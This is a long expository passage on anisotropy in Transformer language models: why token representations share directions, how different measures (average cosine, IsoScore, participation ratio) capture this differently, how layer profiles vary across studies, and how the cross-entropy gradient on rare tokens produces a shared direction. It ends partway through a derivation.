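# Anisotropy in Transformer language models: why token representations point the same way, and what this does to interpretability

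## How a Transformer represents tokens, and what anisotropy means

In language models, anisotropy means that a model's internal vectors are spread unevenly across the possible directions. Researchers study it mostly in Transformers, the family of neural networks behind nearly all large language models. A Transformer represents each piece of text it processes as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In many models, these vectors point in nearly the same direction even when the pieces of text are unrelated.

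*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports anisotropy in three early language models. In the last layer of one of them, OpenAI's GPT-2, two words picked at random had an almost perfect similarity score. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports average similarities between 0.86 and 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, for six representative newer models from five families. Researchers still disagree about what causes anisotropy and how much harm it does. This matters for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model computes by examining its internals, because much of that work involves comparing the directions of vectors.

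### From token to prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token in the model's vocabulary has a row in an embedding matrix, and that row is the token's first vector, with d coordinates. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, set d to 512 and added a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. In current models, d ranges from hundreds to tens of thousands.

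The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). With xᵢ for the vector of token i as it enters the layer, the computation is

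xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Attention(LayerNorm(x₁), …, LayerNorm(xₙ))ᵢ

xᵢ″ = xᵢ′ + MLP(LayerNorm(xᵢ′))

A token's representation, or hidden state, at one layer is the value of the stream for that token at that layer. The xᵢ at the start of the first sum is the skip connection, which carries the old vector past the block unchanged. Only attention lets one token's vector influence another's.

The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to d coordinates. In the 2017 model, the function set negative numbers to zero, and the intermediate vector had 2,048 coordinates, four times as many as the stream.

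LayerNorm rescales a vector before a block uses it. For coordinate c,

LayerNorm(x)_c = g_c · (x_c − μ) / σ + b_c

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates of that one vector, and the gain g and bias b are learned. It is easy to misread the subtraction of μ. It removes the average of a single token's own coordinates, a single number, and not the average vector over all tokens. If every token's representation contains the same large vector, LayerNorm leaves nearly all of it in place.

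Vaswani and colleagues put LayerNorm after each addition. Modern language models usually apply it before each block, as in the equations above, so nothing rescales the stream itself. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) points out that the stream therefore accumulates unnormalised outputs, and its vectors grow longer with depth.

After the last layer and a final LayerNorm, the model multiplies the token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary item. Each item's score is the dot product of its row and the token's final vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Vaswani and colleagues "tied" the embedding and unembedding matrices, meaning that both use the same weights. Other models learn the two separately.

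### The attention formula

An attention block contains one or more heads. In a single head, three learned matrices turn each incoming vector (now writing xᵢ for the version after LayerNorm) into a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The head compares the query of token i with the key of every token j by a dot product, and divides by the square root of d_k, the number of coordinates in a key:

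sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_k

A softmax converts these scores into attention weights, and the weights average the values:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

A final matrix W_O maps rᵢ back to d coordinates, and the block adds the result to the stream. When one score is much higher than the rest, nearly all the weight goes to that score's token, and the attention is called "sharp".

Dividing the scores by √d_k keeps them from growing with the head dimension, d_k. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so at d_k = 64 a typical raw score would have a magnitude of about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. The calculation assumes that the coordinates have mean 0, but in trained queries and keys the means may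 not be zero.

A block runs several heads in parallel (eight in the 2017 model), each with its own matrices. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual way of joining the heads' outputs is equivalent to adding them. In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask sets sᵢⱼ to minus infinity for every token j after i, so token i can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

### Cosine similarity and isotropy

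The standard way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, which is convenient because vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer.

A set of vectors is isotropic if it spreads uniformly over all directions. The average cosine between randomly chosen pairs is then 0, and Ethayarajh measures anisotropy by how far this average is from 0. However, an average near 0 doesn't guarantee isotropy. If half the vectors point one way along a line and the other half point the opposite way, their average cosine is close to 0 even though they are far from isotropic. The average cosine therefore detects one kind of unevenness, a direction that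 the vectors share, and this is what most of the literature on Transformers means by "anisotropy". *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses the word more loosely, calling the vectors that a layer adds to the residual stream anisotropic because they cluster around some 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model.

### Why an average cosine of 0.5 is remarkable

An average cosine of 0.5 is very unusual in a space of several hundred dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. It seems ordinary to people used to two or three dimensions because, in a plane, two random directions are within 60° of each other (a cosine of 0.5 or more) a third of the time.

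The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a short argument that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first coordinate axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, since its mean is 0 by symmetry. With 768 dimensions, the size of the smallest GPT-2, the standard deviation is 0.036, so a pair with a cosine of 0.5 would be almost 14 standard deviations from the mean.

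*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the distribution of the angle θ between two random directions. In p dimensions, its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(p−2). For p = 2 this is flat. For p = 768 the density at 60° is about 10⁻⁴⁸ of its value at 90°, and the typical deviation from a right angle is roughly 2°. A large enough collection of random vectors might still be expected to contain some close pairs, so the paper also derives a law for the smallest angle in such a collection. For 50,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, this law gives a cosine of around 0.22 for the closest of more than a billion pairs. An average cosine of 0.5 over randomly chosen pairs is therefore far higher than chance would produce.

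Vectors taken from a trained model can come close to this ideal. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* compares what one layer adds to the residual stream for one token with what the next layer adds for a different token, and finds a mean cosine of −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033. For uniformly random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.016. One would expect the wider spread if the vectors fill only part of the space, but they are still very nearly orthogonal. The full representations usually are not nearly orthogonal. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) compare the average cosines of typical Transformers on several kinds of data with the 95th percentile for isotropic normal vectors of increasing dimension. They conclude that isotropic vectors would be very unlikely to have such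 high cosines. They add that the threshold should depend on the dimension, since the same cosine is stronger evidence of anisotropy in a model with 8,192 dimensions than in one with 768.

### A narrow cone is not a convex hull

Two geometric pictures recur in explanations of anisotropy, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The first is the cone, the set of all vectors, of any length, whose angle with an axis u is at most some α. Representations that share a direction lie in such a cone, and the smaller α is, the higher their cosines with each other. Calling the cone "narrow" can mislead, because in high dimension, vectors that are all at 45° to a common axis but otherwise unrelated have pairwise cosines near 0.5. The angle to the axis falls to about 6° only when the average cosine reaches 0.99. The simplest way to get a cone is a mean shift, in which a vector common to all representations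 moves them away from the origin.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Softmax weights meet both conditions, so the average rᵢ that a head computes always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, as Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) conclude in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) states the same constraint for the convex hull of the token vectors. The two versions agree because W_V is linear, so applying it before or after averaging gives the same result.

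The sharpness of the attention determines where in the hull a head's output lands. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of a vision Transformer whose lemmas hold for attention in general, bounds the distance between the output and the value vector with the highest score. If that score exceeds each of 1,000 others by 10, the output lies within 5% of the hull's diameter from that vector. If attention is perfectly sharp, the output is a corner of the hull. With several heads, the block projects each head's output with that head's W_O and sums the results. The skip connection then adds the token's old vector, so the new representation can lie outside the region that the old ones occupied, even though the hull limits what each head contributes.

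Neither picture implies the other. If the value vectors are the unit vectors along every coordinate axis, in both directions, their hull surrounds the origin and their weighted averages can point anywhere. A head with sharp attention that picks each value equally often then produces outputs with an average cosine of 0, so the outputs lie in the hull but not in a narrow cone. Conversely, a few thousand distinct unit vectors can all lie within 5° of one axis. Every pair then has a cosine above 0.98, but none of the vectors is a weighted average of the others, because an average of different points on a sphere always falls inside it.

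If the value vectors already lie in a cone with α below 90°, every weighted average of them lies in that cone too. Attention weights can therefore preserve a direction that the values share, but the hull property alone doesn't explain why they would share one. The claim that averaging also tends to draw vectors towards each other needs a separate argument.

### Why interpretability researchers care

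Interpretability researchers commonly work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the residual stream. Comparing the directions of two representations is then the natural way to check whether they have something in common. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that safety research increasingly focuses on the residual stream and often studies it by the cosine similarity of tokens. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* looks for harmful prompts by the angle at which their representations deviate.

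When representations share a direction, a cosine similarity has to be compared with the average for unrelated words. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose representations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, this would show that the model hardly distinguishes the contexts. But if unrelated words average 0.99, it shows that the model does distinguish the contexts, because the word's representations are less alike than those of words picked at random.

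Other methods read single coordinates of the stream, or correlate them one at a time between inputs. In trained models, some coordinates stand out. Timkey and van Schijndel, in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), found two layers of the language model XLNet in which one coordinate supplied more than 99% of the expected cosine similarity between random tokens. Elhage and colleagues, who leave LayerNorm aside, argue that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes no coordinate system special. One could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix to match without changing the model's behavior, so their argument gives no reason to expect any single coordinate to stand out.

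## How anisotropy is measured, and where in a model it appears

The average cosine is one of several measures of anisotropy, and the others often give different results. A mean shift raises the average cosine, but the average can still be 0 when the vectors vary far more along some directions than along others. Most of the other measures detect this stretching but not a mean shift. Published results about where anisotropy appears in a model therefore depend on the measure, and also on which vectors the researchers applied it to.

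### The average cosine depends only on the mean

Write uᵢ for the unit vector in the direction of xᵢ, ū for the mean of n such unit vectors, and A for the average cosine over all pairs of different vectors. Multiplying out ū · ū gives n products of a unit vector with itself, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) cosines between different vectors. Dividing by n² gives

‖ū‖² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) A

With thousands of vectors, 1/n is negligible, so A is effectively the squared length of the mean unit vector ū and can be computed quickly, without sampling pairs. Because A depends only on this length, two clouds with the same ū have the same A, however differently they spread around it.

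For a shifted cloud, A has a simple formula. Suppose every vector is a common vector m plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of d coordinates. For two such vectors, x = m + e and y = m + f,

x · y = ‖m‖² + m · e + m · f + e · f

The last three terms average 0. The squared length of x averages ‖m‖² + dσ², since the noise adds σ² for each coordinate. In high dimension, the dot product and the lengths both stay close to their averages, so

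A ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + dσ²)

### Three clouds in 1,000 dimensions

Three artificial clouds show what this formula picks up and what it leaves out. Each has 1,000 dimensions and noise of variance 1.

In the "flat shift" cloud, the mean is 1 in every coordinate, so ‖m‖² = 1,000 and A ≈ 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. No single coordinate looks unusual. Each has a mean equal to its standard deviation, and about 16% of its values are negative. The shared direction is the sum of a thousand modest offsets. The cosines of individual pairs have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so nearly every pair of vectors is about 60° apart.

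In the "one-coordinate shift" cloud, the mean is 30 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest. This gives ‖m‖² = 900 and A ≈ 900/1,900 = 0.47, almost the same value, but one coordinate accounts for all of the shared direction and the other 999 contain only noise.

The "stretched" cloud has a mean of 0, a variance of 9,000 along one direction and a variance of 1 along each of the others, so 90% of its variance (9,000/9,999) lies along a single direction. Most of the individual cosines are far from 0 (their absolute values average about 0.6), but positive and negative ones cancel. The formula therefore gives A ≈ 0, which is usually read as isotropy.

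### Measures that look at the spread

The partition-function ratio predates the work on Transformers, and researchers first used it on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. For a set of vectors W and a unit vector c, let Z(c) be the sum of exp(c · w) over every w in W. The ratio is

I(W) = min Z(c) / max Z(c)

where c runs over the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the main axes of the cloud as seen from the origin. If the cloud looks the same along every axis, I(W) is 1, and strong anisotropy brings it close to 0.

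I(W) combines the effects of shifting and stretching the cloud, because in the expansion 1 + c · w + (c · w)²/2 of the exponential, the linear term depends on the cloud's mean and the quadratic term on its spread. I(W) also depends on the lengths of the vectors. It is below 10⁻¹³ for the flat shift, the one-coordinate shift and the stretched cloud, but dividing every vector by 100 raises these values to about 0.73, 0.74 and 0.64 without changing any angle.

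Other measures use the covariance matrix, which is computed after subtracting the mean vector. They compare the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that successively capture the most variance. The simplest measure is the top component's share of the total variance, λ₁/Σλᵢ. A common variant is the number of components needed to reach a set share, such as 98%. These measures detect a stretched cloud but not a shift away from the origin, because subtracting the mean removes the shift. The top component's share also doesn't show how evenly the remaining variance is spread.

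Effective rank and the participation ratio use all the components. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values (the square roots of the λᵢ, up to a constant) after rescaling them to sum to 1. The participation ratio, which Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, uses to describe clouds of sentences with related meanings, is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The effective rank and the participation ratio both equal d when all the variances are equal, and 1 when a single direction holds all the variance. In between, they can differ widely. For the stretched cloud, the effective rank is about 737 and the participation ratio about 1.2. The effective rank is so much higher because it uses the square roots of the variances, which reduces the dominant direction from 9,000 times each of the others to 95 times, so the 999 small directions together outweigh it. Computing the entropy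 from the variances instead lowers the effective rank to 2.8. A figure for "effective dimension" is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

IsoScore is a measure that Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, designed to replace the existing ones. It takes the variances along the d principal components, rescales that list so that its length is √d, and measures its distance from a list of ones. Dividing by the largest possible distance gives the isotropy defect δ, and the score is

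ι = ((d − δ²(d − √d))² − d) / (d(d − 1))

The formula looks forbidding, but it hides a familiar quantity. The squared distance from the list of ones is 2d − 2√d · Σλᵢ/√(Σλᵢ²). If one puts this into the formula, most of it cancels, leaving

ι = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

IsoScore is the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a cloud of points varies equally in k of its d dimensions and not at all in the others, its score is (k − 1)/(d − 1). A cloud that varies equally in five of nine dimensions, and only in those, therefore scores 0.5.

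The values below are for the three clouds themselves, without sampling error.

| Measure | Flat shift | One-coordinate shift | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Partition ratio I(W) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | effectively 0 |
| Top component's share of variance | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Effective rank (singular values) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 737 |
| Participation ratio | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.2 |
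| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |

### What each measure misses

Rudman and colleagues ran six tests on five measures, and only IsoScore passed them all. The average cosine passed only the rotation test, because its value stays the same when the data points are rotated. The tests it failed included those that moved the mean and changed the number of dimensions the data filled. The partition ratio failed four tests, and the share of variance in the top components failed three.

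Rudman and colleagues conclude that the average cosine doesn't measure isotropy at all, because they define isotropy as a property of the covariance matrix alone and the average cosine also depends on the mean. But most researchers who study Transformers are interested in how far the mean is shifted from the origin. If a layer's representations varied equally in every direction around a shifted mean, its IsoScore would be 1, and someone who relied on that score would not learn that unrelated tokens could have a cosine of 0.5. The shift in real models can be very large. Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector on Wikipedia text range from −32 to 198.

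They also warn that subtracting the mean gives a perfect isotropy score on both the average cosine and the partition ratio. This is nearly true for the average cosine, as the stretched cloud shows, but it can't be true in general for the partition ratio, because that cloud has a mean of 0 and still gets a ratio of practically 0. Their own tests support this, since the partition ratio passed the one in which a single variance grows much larger than the rest.

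None of the six measures in the table usefully separates the flat shift from the one-coordinate shift, because rotation doesn't affect the measures and rotating one cloud produces nearly the other. But the two shifts are very different for anyone who reads single coordinates. The difference appears in the terms of the sum A ≈ Σ_c ū_c², which divides the average cosine among the coordinates. Every coordinate contributes a thousandth of A in the flat shift, while a single coordinate contributes nearly all of it in the one-coordinate shift. Timkey and van Schijndel used this kind of breakdown to find the dominant coordinates in XLNet.

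The measures based on variance also depend on the number of vectors in the sample, which matters for the results on trained models. For n vectors of isotropic noise in d dimensions, the participation ratio is about d/(1 + d/n), so a sample of 1,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions has an IsoScore of about 0.5 instead of 1. Godoy Ortiz computes the participation ratio for groups of 16 sentences, so it can't exceed 15, no matter how wide the model is.

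They also give more weight to longer vectors, whereas cosine similarity ignores length. If one vector in a thousand is 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for about 91% of the total squared length. The top component may then describe a few tokens rather than all the vectors.

### Layer profiles in the first models

Ethayarajh was the first to measure anisotropy layer by layer in language models, comparing GPT-2 with BERT and ELMo. BERT is a Transformer from Google that reads the text on both sides of each word. ELMo is an older recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and has no self-attention. Ethayarajh ran sentences from public similarity tasks through all three models and computed the average cosine similarity between 1,000 randomly sampled word representations in each layer.

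In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to be more anisotropic in their upper layers, although BERT's average was much higher in its second-to-last layer than in its last. The only isotropic layer was ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters without any context. Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy comes with putting words into context. ELMo's upper layers show that a network can become anisotropic without self-attention.

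Ethayarajh then used these averages as baselines for a word's self-similarity, the average cosine between its representations in different sentences:

corrected self-similarity = self-similarity − average cosine of random words

Corrected self-similarity falls with depth in all three models, so representations in the upper layers are more context-specific. Ethayarajh calls those in GPT-2's last layer almost maximally context-specific because their corrected self-similarity is close to 0.

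Subtracting the baseline A works well when A is moderate, as in GPT-2's middle layers, but near the top of the model it leaves almost no room for differences in self-similarity to show. No cosine can exceed 1, so when the average cosine between random words is 0.99, the corrected self-similarity can't exceed 0.01, even for a word with exactly the same representation in every context. One could divide the corrected score by its maximum, 1 − A, or instead subtract the mean vector from every representation before computing any cosines.

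### Newer models disagree about the middle layers

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) compared anisotropy in encoders and decoders. Encoders, such as BERT, let every token attend to the whole text and are mainly used to represent it. Decoders, such as GPT-2 and Llama, use a causal mask and generate text. The researchers ran Wikipedia text through three families of encoders and several of decoders, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They centred the token representations and measured anisotropy as the share of variance along the top principal component.

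In the decoders, the score followed a bell-shaped curve across the layers, peaking in the middle, while in the encoders it stayed fairly level. According to a summary by AIRI, the authors' research institute, the decoders' scores were close to 1 in the central layers, meaning that a single direction held nearly all the variance.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also followed two decoders, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, through training. The anisotropy score rose and then levelled off. They separately estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions the cloud of representations has locally, from the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In a cloud that is locally D-dimensional, a fraction μ^(−D) of the points has a ratio above μ, and fitting this relation gives D. Averaged over layers, the intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and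 later declined, and according to AIRI it never exceeded 60. Early in training, therefore, the representations became more concentrated overall, while each small neighbourhood gained dimensions.

The bell cannot be compared directly with Ethayarajh's profile for GPT-2, which keeps rising to the last layer, because the bell measures the stretch and Ethayarajh's profile measures mostly the shift. Holmström and colleagues (2026) report both for 21 open models, including the recent Qwen3 and SmolLM3. In four of their five model families, the average cosine rises quickly after the input, plateaus for many layers (above 0.85 at mid-depth) and drops sharply in the last two. The fifth family, XGLM, varies more, and the average cosine in one of its models dips to 0.57 partway through.

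The same study shows that layers with similarly high average cosines can have very different spreads. It measures spread by counting the principal components needed to account for 98% of the variance, in the layer where the languages overlap most. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have average cosines of about 0.99 and representations with 4,096 coordinates, but OPT needs 3,477 components and Qwen3 needs only 2, the minimum the method allows. In terms of the artificial clouds, OPT's layer looks like a pure shift, whereas Qwen3's looks both shifted and stretched. Training can also move a model from one kind to the other. BLOOM-560M needed 20 components before instruction tuning and 2 afterwards.

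These counts conflict with the bell curve. Razzhigaev and colleagues report the bell curve for every decoder they examined, including OPT, and AIRI's description implies that one component dominates the middle layers of each. But Holmström and colleagues needed 2,144 components to explain 90% of the variance at layer 19 of 32 in OPT-6.7B. Both can't be true of the same set of vectors. A few extremely long vectors might explain the difference if only one sample included them, since they would be enough to create a dominant component. Neither study tests this, so for now the bell curve is weak evidence that most tokens in a decoder's middle layers lie along one direction.

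*Isotropy Cliffs* (2026), by Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, finds a profile nearly opposite to the bell-shaped one. They gave four sets of multiple-choice questions to five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and kept only the last token's representation from each prompt. IsoScore was lowest in the early layers, at about 0.004, rose to a peak of about 0.012 in the middle or later layers, and then fell abruptly from one layer to the next. These values are all tiny. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, they correspond to participation ratios of about 17 and 50.

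IsoScore and the top component's share both describe the centred variance, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the reversal. A more likely explanation is that the studies sampled different vectors. Razzhigaev and colleagues took tokens from all positions in running text, while Coskun and colleagues took only the last token of each prompt. When the prompt format is fixed, this token is usually the same. Its vectors in the early layers can then differ only by the small amount of information that attention has added from the question, and such small differences could plausibly lie in few directions.

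The abrupt fall happens where the model's answer becomes readable. In Qwen3-8B, this is between layers 23 and 24. On one set of questions, decoding an answer directly from the representation gave the correct option 33% of the time at layer 23 and 96% at layer 24. Prompts with the same correct option also began to form clusters, and the separation between clusters produces large variance along the few directions that connect them. Across tasks, prompt formats and numbers of worked examples, steeper falls were associated with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in absolute value.

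Coskun and colleagues then tried to show that the fall matters causally. They removed the top 10 principal components just after the fall, which made the representations more isotropic, and accuracy dropped by up to 40%. Doing the same at the three preceding layers had little effect. Qwen3-8B lost little accuracy, because its later layers rebuilt the clusters. But after the fall, the top components are the directions that distinguish the answers, so removing them deletes the answer along with the anisotropy, and we can't tell which loss lowered accuracy. A fairer test would raise isotropy without changing the answer directions, for instance by shrinking other large components.

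### Text that is hard to compress

For a fixed model and layer, the average cosine also depends on the text. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, isolated one property, the text's regularity. They split passages from public-domain books into a long prefix and a short suffix, shuffled the prefix's tokens inside windows of increasing size, and measured only the suffix. Shuffling leaves the suffix and the prefix's word counts unchanged but breaks up phrases and grammar, so a standard compression program can't shrink the prefix as far.

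The average cosine of the suffix tokens rose as the prefix became less compressible. This held in six half-billion-parameter models that Sun and Hsieh trained on the same data and in four Llama 3 models, though the effect was weaker in the largest of these four, which has 70 billion parameters. Two of the small models are purely recurrent, which adds to the evidence from ELMo that the shared direction doesn't require self-attention. The measured tokens stay the same, so the rise can't come from a change in the mix of frequent and rare words.

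A shuffled book is also unlike anything in the training data, so some of the rise might come from unfamiliarity instead of incompressibility. To address this, Sun and Hsieh sorted unshuffled passages by how well they compress, and found a similar trend. Their most extreme values need more caution. One of their small Transformers, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, had very high average cosines on synthetic sequences of 16,000 tokens. They compared these with ordinary books at the training length, so the inputs differed in length as well as regularity.

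Comparisons between two models or two layers need to use the same text. A corpus of code, tables or badly extracted web pages could give a different average cosine from a corpus of novels, even if the model performs equally well on both.

### Causal and bidirectional attention

BERT had lower average cosines than GPT-2 in Ethayarajh's study, and Razzhigaev and colleagues found flatter profiles in encoders. The causal mask might make decoders more anisotropic, but comparing existing models can't confirm this because encoders and decoders also differ in their training objective and data.

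Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, came closer to a controlled comparison by converting a decoder. They used published versions of Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a pruned Llama model, in which other researchers had removed the causal mask and then trained the model further to fill in hidden tokens. Feng and colleagues expected the average cosine to fall. It rose in every layer. (Their conclusion speaks of increased "isotropy", but the measurements and the discussion of them in the same paper show the reverse.)

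This makes it unlikely that the causal mask by itself explains the higher anisotropy of decoders. The converted model also had extra training with a new objective, so the result doesn't show that bidirectional attention increases anisotropy. Other versions of the same model show how much the objective can matter. Some had further contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. The average cosine fell, especially in the later layers, when each matching pair was the same sentence passed through the model twice. With pairs from labelled data, it rose above that of every other version. That version still did better than most others on tests of word meaning, so its high average cosine did not stop a trained classifier from using its representations.

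In the original Sheared-Llama, the average cosine similarity jumps in the second layer, falls back, stays fairly stable through the middle layers and rises again towards the end. Holmström and colleagues, however, found a sharp drop at the end in most of their models. The last layers follow no common pattern, so a figure for one model's final layer is a poor guide to another's.

### Vectors from one sequence or from many

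Random pairs of tokens can come from different texts or from the same one, and this choice changes what their average cosine measures. We can extend the earlier model of a shifted cloud by writing a representation as m + s + e, where m is common to all texts, s is common to the tokens of one text, and e is specific to the token. If the three parts are unrelated, pairs from different texts share only m, and pairs from the same text also share s. If m, s and e have squared lengths of 400, 300 and 300, the average cosine is 0.4 between texts and 0.7 within one.

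Comparing the average similarity of tokens within a text to the average between texts helps distinguish the proposed causes. If attention averages the tokens of one text until they resemble each other, the within-text average has to rise. The between-text average need not change, because each text could converge to its own vector. A high between-text average requires something all the texts share, such as a fixed bias in the weights.

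Ethayarajh found that the similarity between words in the same sentence differed across the early models. In ELMo, these words grew more alike with depth, relative to random words. In BERT, they grew less alike but stayed more alike than random words. In GPT-2, they were no more alike than random words, which suggests that GPT-2's shared direction is common to the whole model rather than specific to each sentence. The figures for BERT may be somewhat too high because the study measures the cosine between each word and the sentence's mean vector, which includes the word itself. Ten mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.32 with their mean, although the cosine between any two of them is 0. Subtracting the average pairwise cosine doesn't remove this excess.

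Feng and colleagues also sampled words from single sentences. In the bidirectional Llama without contrastive training, words from the same sentence became more alike in deeper layers, as did randomly sampled words. Contrastive training on unlabelled sentences lowered the average similarity of random words but made little difference to words in the same sentence. One would expect this pattern if the training removed part of m and left s in place.

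Averaging token vectors into one vector per sentence raises the cosine further, because it shrinks the noise and keeps the shift. In the flat-shift cloud, averaging 20 independent vectors cuts the noise from 1,000 to 50 and raises the average cosine from 0.5 to 1,000/1,050, or 0.95. Holmström and colleagues saw an effect of this kind in real models, using a score for how well different languages mix among each other's nearest neighbours. Subtracting the mean representation changed the score by at most 0.010 for tokens but by up to 0.127 for sentence averages, with the largest changes in the most anisotropic models.

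The dominant directions of such averages can hide the differences in meaning that a researcher is looking for. Godoy Ortiz wrote 1,200 sentences in five languages to express 40 simple properties, such as being hot, and computed sentence averages in every layer of four open decoders, including Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2. Sentences about the same property should have the highest cosine similarity, followed by sentences about related properties and then unrelated ones. In a band of layers in each model, the similarities of the three groups followed this order without overlap, but only after Godoy Ortiz subtracted the mean and removed a few top principal components, which mostly encoded things like the language of the sentence.

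## How the training loss and word frequencies push representations in one direction

The oldest explanation of anisotropy in Transformers concerns the unembedding matrix, at the model's output. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained the original Transformer to translate English into German and examined its word vectors, which served as both the embedding and unembedding matrix. Nearly all pairs of vectors had a positive cosine similarity. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method that doesn't use a Transformer, were spread all around the origin. Gao and colleagues attributed the difference to the training loss and the rarity of most words.

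### The gradient on a single token's vector

Write h for the final vector at some position, eᵢ for the unembedding row of vocabulary item i, and t for the token that actually comes next. The model gives item i the probability

pᵢ = exp(eᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ · h)

and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −log p_t = −e_t · h + log Σⱼ exp(eⱼ · h)

Differentiating the second term with respect to eᵢ gives pᵢh. The first term contributes −h if i is the target and nothing otherwise, so

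∂L/∂eᵢ = (pᵢ − δᵢₜ) h

where δᵢₜ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other item. Gradient descent moves each vector against its gradient. The target's vector moves towards h, by an amount proportional to 1 − p_t, and every other vector moves directly away from h, by an amount proportional to its own pᵢ. Because all the non-targets move in the same direction, researchers call this the "common enemy effect".

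For a rare token, the pushes outweigh the pulls. In an untrained model with 50,000 vocabulary items, each pᵢ is about 0.00002. Over ten million positions, a token that occurs once gets one pull of size 1 and pushes that add up to 200. A token that occurs 100,000 times gets the same 200 in pushes but 100,000 in pulls. Pushes and pulls balance at a frequency of 1 in 50,000, and most of a vocabulary is rarer than that. In a corpus of CNN articles, the less frequent half of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens makes up about 2% of the text.

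The pushes add up to a large displacement only if the hidden states have something in common. If the h vectors pointed equally in all directions, the pushes would mostly cancel. But the loss also gives the hidden states a shared direction. Its gradient with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ − e_t

With fᵢ for the frequency of item i and V for the number of items, the average descent step in an untrained model is proportional to

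Σᵢ fᵢeᵢ − (1/V) Σᵢ eᵢ

On average, final hidden states move towards the output vectors of frequent tokens. This helps prediction by giving each token a baseline score. To make a common word 100,000 times as probable as a rare one, the model needs a score difference of ln(100,000), or about 11.5. A vector m that all the final hidden states share provides this difference in every context if m · (e_common − e_rare) ≈ 11.5, where e_common and e_rare are the output vectors of the two words. In a model that has no separate bias for each vocabulary item, a shared direction is a simple way to store word frequencies.

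### Words that never occur

Gao and colleagues begin their theory with an extreme case, a token that is in the vocabulary but never in the training text. Suppose that training has finished for everything except this token's vector w. For hidden states h₁, …, h_M, the loss then depends on w only through the average of

log(exp(h_k · w) + C_k)

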